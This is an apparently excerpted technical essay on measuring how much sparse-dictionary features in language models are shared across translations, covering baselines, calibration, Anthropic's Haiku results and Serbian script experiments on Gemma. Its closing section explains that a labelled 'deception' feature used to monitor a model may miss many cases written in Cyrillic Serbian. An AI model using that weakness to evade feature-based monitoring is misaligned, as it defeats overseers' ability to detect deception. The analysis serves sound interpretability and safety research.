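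The calibrated score thus depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the overlap. It is useful for testing whether a layer shows any relation between texts and their translations. A correction based on $J_0$ is better for describing how large that relation is, because $J_0$ doesn't shift systematically with the number of texts.

### Calibrating the best layer

Gröger and colleagues also give a bound for how much picking the highest layer inflates the score. If scores without any real relation have mean $\mu$ and typical spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum of $M$ of them satisfies

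$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$, even if the scores are correlated. The growth is slow but doesn't stop. Comparing every layer of one 62-layer model with every layer of another gives 3,844 scores. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest exceeds the mean by about 3.6 standard deviations, against 2.3 for the layers of a single model.

The solution is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled translations. For each random order of the translations, one applies that order at every layer, computes each layer's score and keeps only the highest. The $K$ maxima then replace the shuffled scores in the test above, and the observed maximum replaces $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Using one order for all layers preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers, which determines how much the maximum is inflated.

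Calibrating each layer separately and then taking the highest result doesn't correct for the number of layers. Gröger and colleagues tried it on pairs of artificial models that had between 2 and 128 layers of unrelated random numbers. The highest raw score and the highest separately calibrated score both rose with the number of layers. The score stayed flat only when they calibrated the maximum itself.

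The baseline for feature overlap differs between layers, so one can correct each layer's score for its own $J_0$ before taking the maximum. The test remains valid for any summary of the layers, as long as one applies the same correction and summary to the true order and to every shuffled order.

A small p-value for the maximum indicates that overlap in some layer is higher than chance would explain, but it doesn't establish where the peak is. To check whether the peak is at layer 20 rather than layer 25, one can resample the texts many times and see how much the layer with the highest overlap varies.

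Calibration can overturn a published trend. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which neural networks come to represent the world in more similar ways as they improve, even if some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues repeated their test on 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, again taking the best layers. They then measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability:

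| Similarity measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

CKA and Procrustes compare the overall arrangement of all the items in the two models. Mutual nearest neighbours measures the share of each item's ten closest items that the two models have in common. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. Calibration removed much of the global trend and reduced the similarity, but a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and all 204 pairings were still significantly more similar than chance.

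The measures fared differently because of their chance levels. CKA's chance level grows with the length of the activation vectors, which are longer in larger models. For mutual nearest neighbours, every other item is equally likely to be a neighbour by chance, so the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, here 10/1,023 or about 0.01, whatever the size of the model. IoU also compares sets, but its chance level isn't fixed in this way, because some features fire on nearly every text and others on almost none.

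### Difference, ratio or corrected score

With $J$ and $J_0$ for each layer, there are several ways to combine them. The difference $J - J_0$ and the ratio $J/J_0$ are the most obvious. A third formula divides the difference by the largest value it could have:

$$J_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}$$

Three invented layers show that the choice matters.

| Layer | $J$ | $J_0$ | Difference | Ratio | Corrected score |
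|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

A looks more language-independent than B by raw overlap, but all three corrections reverse that order. The ranking of B and C depends on the correction. B has the larger difference and by far the larger ratio, but C has the higher corrected score because its translations close half of the gap between its baseline of 0.60 and 1, compared with little more than a quarter of the gap for B.

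The difference is a reasonable choice when the baselines are similar across layers. Readers can check it against a plot of the two curves, and its standard error is easy to estimate. However, a higher baseline lowers the largest difference a layer can have, which is 0.40 for C and 0.90 for B.

A ratio makes sense when all the overlaps are small, as they may be with a very wide dictionary, and researchers want to know how many times more features translations share than unrelated texts do. The ratio can't exceed $1/J_0$, which is 10 for B and 1.67 for C. It is also sensitive to errors in a small baseline. If B's true baseline were 0.12 instead of 0.10, its ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.9, while its corrected score would fall only from 0.28 to 0.26.

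The corrected score is the most suitable of the three for comparing layers whose baselines differ. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which statisticians use to measure agreement between two human raters. Gröger and colleagues tested it alongside plain subtraction, their own calibrated score and a z-score, which divides the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. On unrelated data, all of them reliably gave the right baseline except the z-score, which was wrong when the shuffled scores were skewed. The z-score would also rise with the number of texts, which makes it a poor measure of how much two languages share.

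A corrected score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the remaining features are shared, because IoU is not a share. Suppose that the two active sets have equal size, that a fixed group of features fires on every text and accounts for the whole baseline, and that translations share a fraction $s$ of their other features. Working back from the IoU gives

$$s = \frac{2}{1+J} \cdot \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}.$$

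This comes to 0.22 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.56 for C. The order is the same as for the corrected score, but B and C are closer together. Since all these conversions rest on assumptions, a study should publish $J$ and $J_0$ for each layer so that others can apply their own conversions.

### A paraphrase as the upper reference

The corrected score uses an overlap of 1 as its target, but even same-language sentences with the same meaning don't reach it. In Karne's data, English sentences and their English paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.63. Some of the gap between an English sentence and a Russian one may therefore come from differences in wording. This applies directly to Karne's figure of 0.39, because the Russian sentences in that comparison are translations of the paraphrases.

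Replacing 1 with the paraphrase overlap gives a corrected score of (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.63 − 0.13) = 0.52, compared with 0.30 when the maximum is set to 1. By this measure, the English–Russian pairs have about half as much overlap above the unrelated-text baseline as paraphrases, which change only the wording.

Strictly speaking, the paraphrases need their own baseline. Two English sentences share features for English, so unrelated English sentences probably overlap by more than 0.13. Karne compares the paraphrases with identical text, not with unrelated English text. If unrelated English sentences overlapped by 0.20, the excess for paraphrases would be 0.43 instead of 0.50, and the English–Russian excess of 0.26 would be 60% of the paraphrase excess.

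How the paraphrases are made also matters. Karne used Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to leave names, numbers and technical terms unchanged. The paraphrases therefore repeat some of the original's tokens, whereas the Russian versions spell the names in Cyrillic. Looser paraphrases would probably overlap less with the originals and make the Russian sentences look closer to the attainable maximum.

### What survives translation

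Subtracting the unrelated-text baseline removes features that fire regardless of content. It doesn't isolate meaning, because a translation has more in common with the original than what the sentence claims:

- Numerals often stay the same, and between languages with one alphabet so do many names.
- Cognates such as English "hospital" and Spanish "hospital" can produce identical tokens.
- Topic words have equivalents in the other language, so a feature for floods can fire on both versions whatever they assert about the flood.

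Re-pairing the texts removes all of these matches along with the match in meaning, so they count toward excess overlap. A layer that only listed the topics of a sentence could score highly without distinguishing "the river flooded the village" from "the village drained the river". Choosing languages with different scripts reduces the matches from shared spelling in names and cognates, but digits still match. A feature for a particular politician may also fire on both spellings of the name. Such a feature is shared across languages, but it is weak evidence that the layer represents the whole sentence in a common form.

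Better controls would change what the sentence claims but keep its names and topic. For the English sentence "the river flooded the village in 2019", one could compare the French translation with a French sentence about the same river, village and year that says the village escaped the flood. A negated translation would be an even stricter control, because it keeps almost every word. If the true translation overlaps with the English sentence more than these alternatives do, the layer must be sensitive to more than names and topics.

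A small gap would be hard to interpret because negation may change only one or two features. For the sets of 20 and 25 features with 15 in common, losing one shared match lowers the IoU only from 0.50 to 0.45, even if that feature carries the entire difference in meaning. It would therefore help to check which features change and to use enough sentences to detect a small effect.

Kialy and colleagues apply a related control to slang. They use words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" for a historical blaze in London and as praise for a film, and record features only at those words. Because the word is the same in both uses, a feature that separates them must depend on context. This control doesn't test negation or opposing claims about one topic.

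Even this shuffling could be stricter. Kialy and colleagues shuffle labels across all the words of a language, and their English and Hebrew word lists both include the word for "fire". If that word happened to be slang more often than average in both collections, a feature for literal fire could enter both top-100 lists. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would control for this.

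## Translated paragraphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used largely the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same pattern in a few other short prompts, even when the translations shared no tokens. They measured feature overlap on whole paragraphs to estimate how far this sharing extends beyond hand-picked prompts.

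### The experiment and its results

The procedure had four steps:

1. Collect paragraphs on a wide range of topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude.
2. Run every version through the model and record which features fire anywhere in the text.
3. Compute the IoU for each paragraph, each pair of languages and each layer.
4. Compute the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline.

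The active features were highly language-specific at the beginning and end of the model, but versions of a paragraph in different languages shared more features in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues note that this fits the usual three-stage account of language models. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet.

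The results appear in a figure, and the text doesn't give IoU values or the number and length of the paragraphs. The comparison is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the differences (more sharing in the middle layers, more in Haiku) than for their size.

The position of the rise depends partly on the dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, compares it with separate transcoders for each layer on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which every feature was about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1.

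Similarly, if the model kept amplifying a French word through the first ten layers, a cross-layer transcoder might register the French-specific feature only at layer 1. The middle layers would then look more language-independent than they would with sparse autoencoders. But the rise is unlikely to be only an artefact. Karne used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B, and the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases still peaked in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57.

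### From overlap to a common format

Lindsey and colleagues state the reasoning behind the experiment in one sentence, which separates into two premises and a conclusion:

1. The same features fire on a text and on its translation.
2. Those features do not fire on unrelated texts.
3. The model must therefore represent the text in a format common to both languages.

The first premise is only partly true, because the early and late layers share much less than the middle ones. An active set also leaves out where in the paragraph a feature fired and how strongly. A feature for public institutions might fire on "court" in the English version and only on the word for "hospital" in the Chinese one, and it would still count as a match.

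The translations could also have raised the overlap. A Claude model wrote them, though Lindsey and colleagues don't specify which one, and a related model may produce French and Chinese wording that suits Haiku's features. If the paragraphs were originally in English, the French–Chinese pairs are two translations of the same English text and may both follow its phrasing. Repeating the test with professional translations, or with paragraphs first written in French or Chinese, would show how much this matters.

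Taken literally, the second premise is false, because some features fire on nearly every text. The experiment can support a weaker version, that translations share more features than unrelated paragraphs do. An audit in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates why some such comparison is essential. The audit covered features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a reasoning problem. Several of the most consistently shared features fired on the full stop or colon between the reasoning and the answer. Another fired on the word that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English or "ist" in German.

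Those features are shared across languages, but they would presumably fire just as readily on two unrelated problems, so a baseline of unrelated texts would remove them from the excess overlap. The baseline for Haiku uses the right language pairs, and it should likewise remove features that respond to punctuation or to the general style of the paragraphs. But Lindsey and colleagues don't mention matching the unrelated paragraphs for length or topic.

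Even if both premises held, the common format could still be English. Lindsey and colleagues find that English has a special status in Haiku, because the model's multilingual features tend to connect more strongly to English output words than to those in other languages. They conclude that the features are multilingual, with English as the default output.

A feature can also fire on both versions of a paragraph without playing the same role in each, and IoU counts it as shared whether or not it affects the output. Lindsey and colleagues classed 27 features from the antonym prompts as multilingual. Of these, 20 fired on the prompt in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit diagrams for all three.

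The score could also be too low because of feature splitting, so Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they measure only a lower bound. If the dictionary contained one feature for largeness in French and another for largeness in Chinese, IoU would not count them as a match, even if both had the same effect on later layers.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a related problem in a review of circuit research on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features. They found that transcoders can break up geometric structures inside a model. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, while transcoders break the same task into separate features for particular combinations of digits. If a model represented several languages in one such structure, a transcoder might also split it into features that look unrelated.

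The measured overlap isn't a lower bound on how much meaning the languages share, because shared names, digits and topic words raise it whether or not the model represents what the paragraph claims. It would be a lower bound if feature splitting were the only source of error.

### More than twice the proportion

In its public summary of the research, Anthropic says that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The sentence follows a description of the "opposite of small" prompts, but the figure more likely comes from the paragraph experiment, because that is where the technical paper compares the two models.

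Anthropic does not specify whether it subtracted the unrelated-text baseline. Two invented cases show how much that could matter.

| | Smaller model | Haiku | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: translation overlap | 0.15 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| Case 1: unrelated-text baseline | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
| Case 1: difference | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Case 2: translation overlap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Case 2: unrelated-text baseline | 0.22 | 0.20 | |
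| Case 2: difference | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

"More than twice" could describe either case. In the first, the raw overlap more than doubles, but most of the increase comes from features that also fire on unrelated text. In the second, the raw overlap rises by only a third, but the excess over the unrelated-text baseline is two and a half times as large.

The word "proportion" is also ambiguous. If it means IoU, then for sets of equal size, a doubling from 0.20 to 0.40 means the share of each text's features that also fire on the other text rises from 0.33 to 0.57, a factor of only 1.7. The ratio would also depend on which layers and languages were measured. The pairs without a common alphabet improved most, so a figure for English and Chinese alone would probably be higher than an average over all three pairs.

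The summary doesn't name the smaller model either. It is probably the 18-layer research model that Lindsey and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements as the other target of their research. Ameisen and colleagues describe the largest dictionaries they trained for each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
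| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

By these figures, an average feature fires about once every 114,000 tokens in the smaller model and once every 128,000 in Haiku. These rates are close, so any large difference between the two models' baselines would have to come from how unevenly the features fire, which can't be determined from the averages.

The other differences could bias the comparison in either direction. Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features and may split concepts more finely, which would lower its overlap and make the reported gain an underestimate. But its reconstruction error is also almost twice as large. If the features it misses were mainly rare ones specific to French or Chinese, Haiku would look more language-independent than it is.

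Lindsey and colleagues present the gain as an effect of scale and suggest that general representations are linked to a model's capabilities. With only two models, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other causes. Haiku is a finished commercial product and the other is a research model, and the two may have been trained on different mixtures of languages.

The smaller model may also have understood Chinese poorly. Chinese text would then activate few of the features that respond to the same content in English, and a model with better Chinese would improve most on the same pairs as Haiku did. Alternatively, English and French share so many letters and word fragments that even a weak model can match them by spelling, which leaves less room for improvement. Testing the effect of scale itself would require several models trained on the same text, with comparable feature dictionaries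 and a separate measure of how well each model understands each language.

Anthropic also concludes that Claude may be able to learn something in one language and use it in another. High overlap would make this more plausible, but the experiment didn't involve any learning. A direct test would be to train a model on a new fact in French and then ask about it in Chinese.

### Why overlap rises with text length

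In September 2025, Jermyn and Gurnee of Anthropic's interpretability team revisited the measurement in *Circuits Updates*. They report that the IoU of translations increases with the length of the text, and they consider two explanations.

The first explanation is that much of the overlap has nothing to do with meaning. Some features may fire weakly because the model is uncertain or the dictionary is imperfect, and others track the position in the text. All of these are more likely to enter both active sets when the text is longer. The second explanation is that the model builds a fuller representation as it processes the text, and the two languages share more and more of that representation. Jermyn and Gurnee initially thought the second more likely because the original results agreed with their intuitions about models and language, but they decided to test it.

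Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first and last sentences of English paragraphs and their French translations. First and last sentences are about the same length on average, so they argue that the two scores should be similar if the trend came from meaningless firing that accumulates over longer text. If the model instead builds up a fuller representation as it processes the paragraph, the last sentence should score higher. The last sentence did score higher, and the distribution of the differences was strongly skewed in that direction.

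By itself, this result is weaker than it seems, because factors other than sentence length could affect the overlap. Features that fire mainly late in a text would also raise the overlap of last sentences, whatever those sentences were about. Haiku also has features for the beginning of a document in a particular language. If these fire mostly in first sentences, they lower the overlap there, because the English and French versions don't share them, and the overlap of last sentences looks higher by comparison.

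Jermyn and Gurnee therefore repeated the comparison with unrelated texts, pairing English first sentences with unrelated French first sentences and doing the same for last sentences. Unrelated first sentences overlapped more than unrelated last sentences, the reverse of the earlier difference.

This baseline is what separates the two explanations. Late-position features would fire on unrelated last sentences too, and document-opening features would fire on unrelated first sentences, so either kind would raise the score of last sentences relative to first sentences in both comparisons. Invented numbers illustrate the difference:

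| | First sentences | Last sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated texts, if features unrelated to meaning cause the rise | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated texts, if a fuller representation causes it | 0.15 | 0.11 |

In the middle row, the excess overlap stays at 0.15. In the bottom row, it grows from 0.15 to 0.25, more than the raw increase for translations. As the model processes what each paragraph is about, overlap falls between unrelated paragraphs and rises between a paragraph and its translation. Jermyn and Gurnee observed the pattern in the bottom row, but they don't report its size in the text.

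Some of the fall in the baseline could still be due to position rather than diverging content. All first sentences begin at the start of the input, so position features should match well even between unrelated texts. Last sentences begin at different points because paragraphs differ in length, so position features should match less well there. Position can't explain why translations overlap more in their last sentences.

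It is also unclear what "fuller representation" means. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens in Haiku, apparently to keep track of context. A volcano feature that first fires in the opening sentence might stay active until the end of the paragraph and raise the last sentence's overlap, even if that sentence is about tourism. This would count as a representation built up in context, but it would require much less than a deeper understanding of the last sentence.

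To separate these possibilities, researchers could present the last sentence on its own or after an unrelated paragraph in the same language. If its overlap with the translation fell sharply, the earlier context must have been raising it. Shuffling the sentences would help control for differences between openings and endings, since an opening often introduces names that a closing sentence only refers back to.

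The test also doesn't show how much of the original trend each explanation accounts for. Chance overlap under the any-token rule grows with text length, so it may contribute to the trend even if the model also builds up a fuller representation. Measuring the unrelated-text baseline at each length would show whether the overlap above that baseline also grows, and by how much.

The follow-up covers only English and French, and its text doesn't name the model or the layers. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes in this series as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Even so, the length effect makes it risky to compare overlap between studies that use texts of different lengths. A layer could look more language-independent on paragraphs than on single sentences because the model has processed more text.

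### Comparable measurements on open models

No one seems to have repeated the paragraph experiment exactly on an open model. In their Neuronpedia review, Lindsey and colleagues describe several independent implementations of the circuit-tracing method, including a public library that supports Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. They include a circuit diagram for Gemma-2-2B completing the French version of the "opposite of small" prompt, but such a diagram shows how the model handles one sentence, not how much of a layer's activity two languages share. The library supports cross-layer transcoders, and its developers are releasing several trained ones, so other groups could now attempt the overlap measurement.

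Harrasse and colleagues use the same kind of dictionary, but they sort features by the languages of the texts that activate them instead of comparing each text with its translation.

Karne's experiment has the closest design. It also compares versions with the same meaning against a baseline of unrelated texts in the same two languages, but it uses single sentences, sparse autoencoders and only the last token. Karne chose the last token because it was the only option that cleanly separated the comparisons from their baselines. Averaging over all tokens kept the comparisons in the same order but made them harder to tell apart from unrelated text.

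This calls for caution about the any-token rule used for Haiku, but the problem may be much smaller there. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, an average feature in Karne's dictionary fires at about 1 in 730 sentence endings, whereas an average feature in Haiku's largest dictionary fires on 1 in 128,000 tokens. The set of features active anywhere in a paragraph should therefore fill up far more slowly in Haiku, except for the few features that fire almost everywhere.

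## Experiments that vary script, language, wording and meaning separately

Translating an English paragraph into Chinese changes its writing system, grammar and phrasing at once. When the two versions share only some of their features, as they did in Haiku, any of these changes could explain why the other features differ. A layer might represent the content of both texts identically and still score well below 1 because some of its features respond to Latin letters, or because the translator shifted the emphasis.

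Researchers can use Serbian to change only the script of a text. Serbs write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one spelling into the other without loss. For example, "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same name for Belgrade and are pronounced the same way, but a tokenizer turns them into different tokens.

### Four versions of each sentence

For his later experiment, Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Cyrillic Serbian from FLORES+, a benchmark of professional translations. A short program transliterated the Serbian into Latin letters. Each of the four versions of a sentence also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts in total.

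Any change of meaning in a paraphrase would look like an effect of wording, so two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian unchanged. They corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

The table gives the IoU of the last-token active sets in Gemma-3-27B, averaged over all 62 layers. The last column converts each IoU into the share of each text's features that also fire on the other text, assuming the two active sets are the same size.

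| What differs | Texts compared | Mean IoU | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

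Replacing every letter of a Serbian sentence changes the set of active features less than rewording an English sentence. The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. Their corrected score of 0.30 would rise to about 0.51 at the peak overlap of 0.57, if the baseline there is also near its average.

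The language comparison isolates a single variable less well than the script comparison does. Karne treats the wording as unchanged between the Serbian and Russian sentences, but a translation can't keep the same words. The two languages are also closely related and have many similar words, so the 0.50 overlap doesn't show how much would remain between less closely related languages.

### Matching the baselines

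Each of Karne's baselines for script and language keeps the property under test and changes everything else. That makes them different from unrelated texts in the same languages and scripts as the main comparison:

| Comparison | Karne's baseline | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Script: Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic and unrelated Russian | Serbian Cyrillic and unrelated Serbian Latin |
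| Language: Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Serbian Cyrillic and unrelated Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic and unrelated Russian |
| Wording: English and English paraphrase | Identical text (IoU of 1) | English and unrelated English |
| Meaning: English and Russian paraphrase | English and unrelated Russian | English and unrelated Russian |

Only the meaning comparison has a matched baseline. Karne's baseline for script can show that shared language, wording and meaning together produce more overlap than a shared alphabet does. It can't serve as $J_0$ in the corrected score, because unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences may share fewer features than two unrelated Serbian sentences.

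Swapping the script and language baselines would easily fix the problem, since each would then match its comparison. Karne plots the two curves but doesn't state their averages. The wording comparison needs unrelated English pairs, which his published dataset also contains.

The missing averages matter most for the language comparison. If unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences overlapped by 0.29, its corrected score would be 0.30, the same as for meaning. Sharing an alphabet would then have added no overlap beyond that between unrelated texts in that alphabet.

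For script, Karne's earlier experiment gives a rough idea of the matched baseline. It covered five sizes of Gemma 3, with 30 short sentences, dictionaries of 65,536 features and three or four layers per model. The corrected scores below follow from his averages:

| | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
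| Unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Corrected score when the script changes | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Corrected score when the wording changes (Serbian Latin) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The raw overlap between scripts rises by less than a third from the smallest model to the largest, while the corrected score almost quadruples. More than half of the increase in the gap between raw overlap and the unrelated-text baseline comes from the baseline falling. In the smallest model, rewording a sentence preserves more than changing its script does, but in models with 4 billion parameters or more, changing the script preserves more.

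This trend needs confirmation, because each model has its own dictionaries and 30 sentences is a small sample. In the later experiment, the baselines of the 1B, 12B and 27B models are nearly identical, so some of the fall may come from the dictionaries or the choice of sentences.

Applying the earlier baselines for the 27B model to the later experiment gives corrected scores of about 0.66 for script and 0.54 for wording. These scores are rough because the dictionaries differ, but changing the script would still affect the features less than changing the wording unless the script baseline were about twice as high.

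### How the overlap changes with depth

The overlap between scripts stays high through most of Gemma-3-27B and drops sharply near the output. The overlap between Serbian and Russian starts high and declines through the second half of the network, while the overlap between paraphrases stays about the same throughout. The late drop for scripts is plausible, because the next word has to be in Cyrillic after one text and in Latin letters after the other. Karne makes no strong claim about these curves.

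The early layers are harder to interpret because most of the sentences end in a full stop, which is the same token in every version. Before attention has brought in much from the rest of the sentence, the features active at that position will mostly reflect the full stop itself. Haiku's early layers looked highly language-specific when Lindsey and colleagues counted features from every token. High overlap in the early layers at the last token of Karne's sentences doesn't contradict that result, because the words that differ are elsewhere in the text.

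### Other dictionaries, models and token counts

The order of the four comparisons doesn't change in wider dictionaries or in ones that allow more features to fire at once. The general pattern is the same in Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, though the curves are noisier for the 1B model.

Karne also tested Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and dictionaries from another group. Meaning again peaks in the middle layers, well above its baseline, and script again has the highest overlap. But the average for script is only 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B, and paraphrases score between 0.4 and 0.6 at every layer, so the advantage of script over wording must be small in Llama. The absolute scores depend on the model and dictionary, which makes them weak evidence about language models in general.

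Cyrillic spelling might lower the overlap by producing more tokens. On average, a Serbian sentence has 5.4 more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, but this difference correlates only weakly with the overlap (r = −0.17). This correlation doesn't test whether it matters which tokens are used, because nearly every word has different tokens in the two scripts.

### What the pooling comparison can establish

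Karne tried three pooling rules, and only using the last token cleanly separated the comparisons from their baselines. Averaging over the tokens gave curves that varied erratically from layer to layer, and taking the maximum pushed the scores of even unrelated sentences close to 1.

Taking the maximum looks like the any-token rule used for Haiku, since a feature's maximum strength is above zero whenever it fires on any token. The same is true of its average, because strengths are never negative. If Karne had pooled feature strengths and kept his cutoff of zero, the maximum and the average would have produced the same active sets.

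They gave different results, so he probably pooled the model's activations first and then passed the pooled vector through the dictionary. Taking each entry's largest value across a sentence produces a vector unlike any activation the dictionary learned from. That vector could easily activate the same large group of features for every text, which would also explain why the overlap is higher than it would be if features fired independently at each token.

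The saturation is therefore weaker evidence against the any-token rule than it first appears. But if long texts push both the translation overlap and its baseline close to 1, small errors in either one can change the corrected score a lot. With a translation overlap of 0.97, the corrected score is 0.40 if the baseline is 0.95, but only 0.25 if the baseline is 0.96.

Reading only the last token has a different drawback, because it misses features that the model no longer represents at the full stop. A feature for violins may fire on the word "violin" but not on the last token, so it never enters the active set. The any-token rule would include it, because that rule counts features that fire anywhere in the sentence.

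### Labelled features that miss the same content in Serbian

An overlap of 0.73 still leaves some features that fire on one spelling and not on the other. Karne's second analysis follows individual features to see which content they miss. It uses labels from Neuronpedia, where a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description such as "Olympic athletes". The procedure was as follows:

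1. Find features that fire on an English sentence and on its Russian paraphrase, at the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels.
2. Keep those whose label describes content, and drop those whose label describes spelling, formatting or a language.
3. Count how often each feature fails to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic/Latin |
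|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features miss the Serbian versions 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the English paraphrase. They miss the Cyrillic Serbian version 1.35 times as often as the Latin-script one, although the two differ only in script. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

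The gap is wider in the smaller Gemma-3-1B, where the features at layer 22 miss 54% of the Serbian versions and 6% of the English paraphrases. Labels from a second language model give nearly the same Cyrillic/Latin ratios in Gemma-3-27B, so the difference doesn't depend on which model wrote the labels.

The fourfold figure overstates how much worse the features do in Serbian. Karne chose features because they fired in English and Russian, which favours both languages over Serbian. The Serbian miss rate at layer 53 is about twice that of the Russian originals. The Cyrillic/Latin ratio avoids this bias because Karne used neither Serbian version to choose the features.

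The trend with depth also needs correcting, because the selected features fire on unrelated sentences more often at layer 16 than at layer 53, and a feature that fires on everything never misses. One correction is to divide each miss rate by the miss rate on unrelated sentences in the same language and script, and subtract the result from 1. The resulting score is 0 for a feature whose firing doesn't depend on content and 1 for a feature that never misses.

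| | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On this measure, the features become more reliable with depth in English, stay the same in Latin Serbian and get worse only in Cyrillic Serbian. The miss rates on unrelated sentences at layer 16 are uncertain (between 68% and 92% for English), so the changes are approximate. Still, Latin misses could increase largely because the features fire less often on all text.

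Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in training. English makes up 40–45% of the web pages in recent Common Crawl snapshots, Russian 6–7% and Serbian about 0.2–0.27%. By one estimate, about 70% of written Serbian is in Latin letters. The miss rates follow the same order, but Gemma's training mixture could differ from these figures.

Other models also have more trouble with Cyrillic Serbian. In *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024), every model answered questions better after training on the Latin version of a Serbian dataset than on the Cyrillic one. The paper again attributes this to the models having seen much less Cyrillic text beforehand. This supports the link between exposure and performance, but not the inference from performance to individual features.

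### High overlap and unreliable labels

An average overlap of 0.73 implies that about 16% of a sentence's features disappear when the script changes, or three or four features in a sentence with 22 active ones. This is consistent with some features failing to activate on a quarter or a third of Cyrillic sentences.

Features that respond to content probably disappear more often than this. If five of the 22 fire on every text, all the missing ones come from the other 17, and about 20% of those would be absent. The average can therefore be high even when features that respond to content are often missing.

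This is a practical problem for anyone who monitors a model through labelled features. Suppose an auditor wants to detect deception and finds a feature with that label at layer 53. If it behaved like the average feature in Karne's sample, it would fire on about 93% of reworded English cases but only 65% of the same cases in Cyrillic Serbian. Neither the label nor a test in English would reveal the difference.

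Moving to an earlier layer reduces the gap between languages but causes many more false alarms. Monitoring several features could help. Three features that each miss 35% of cases would all miss the same case only 4% of the time if their misses are independent. If all three fail because the model has seen little Cyrillic Serbian, the improvement will be much smaller.

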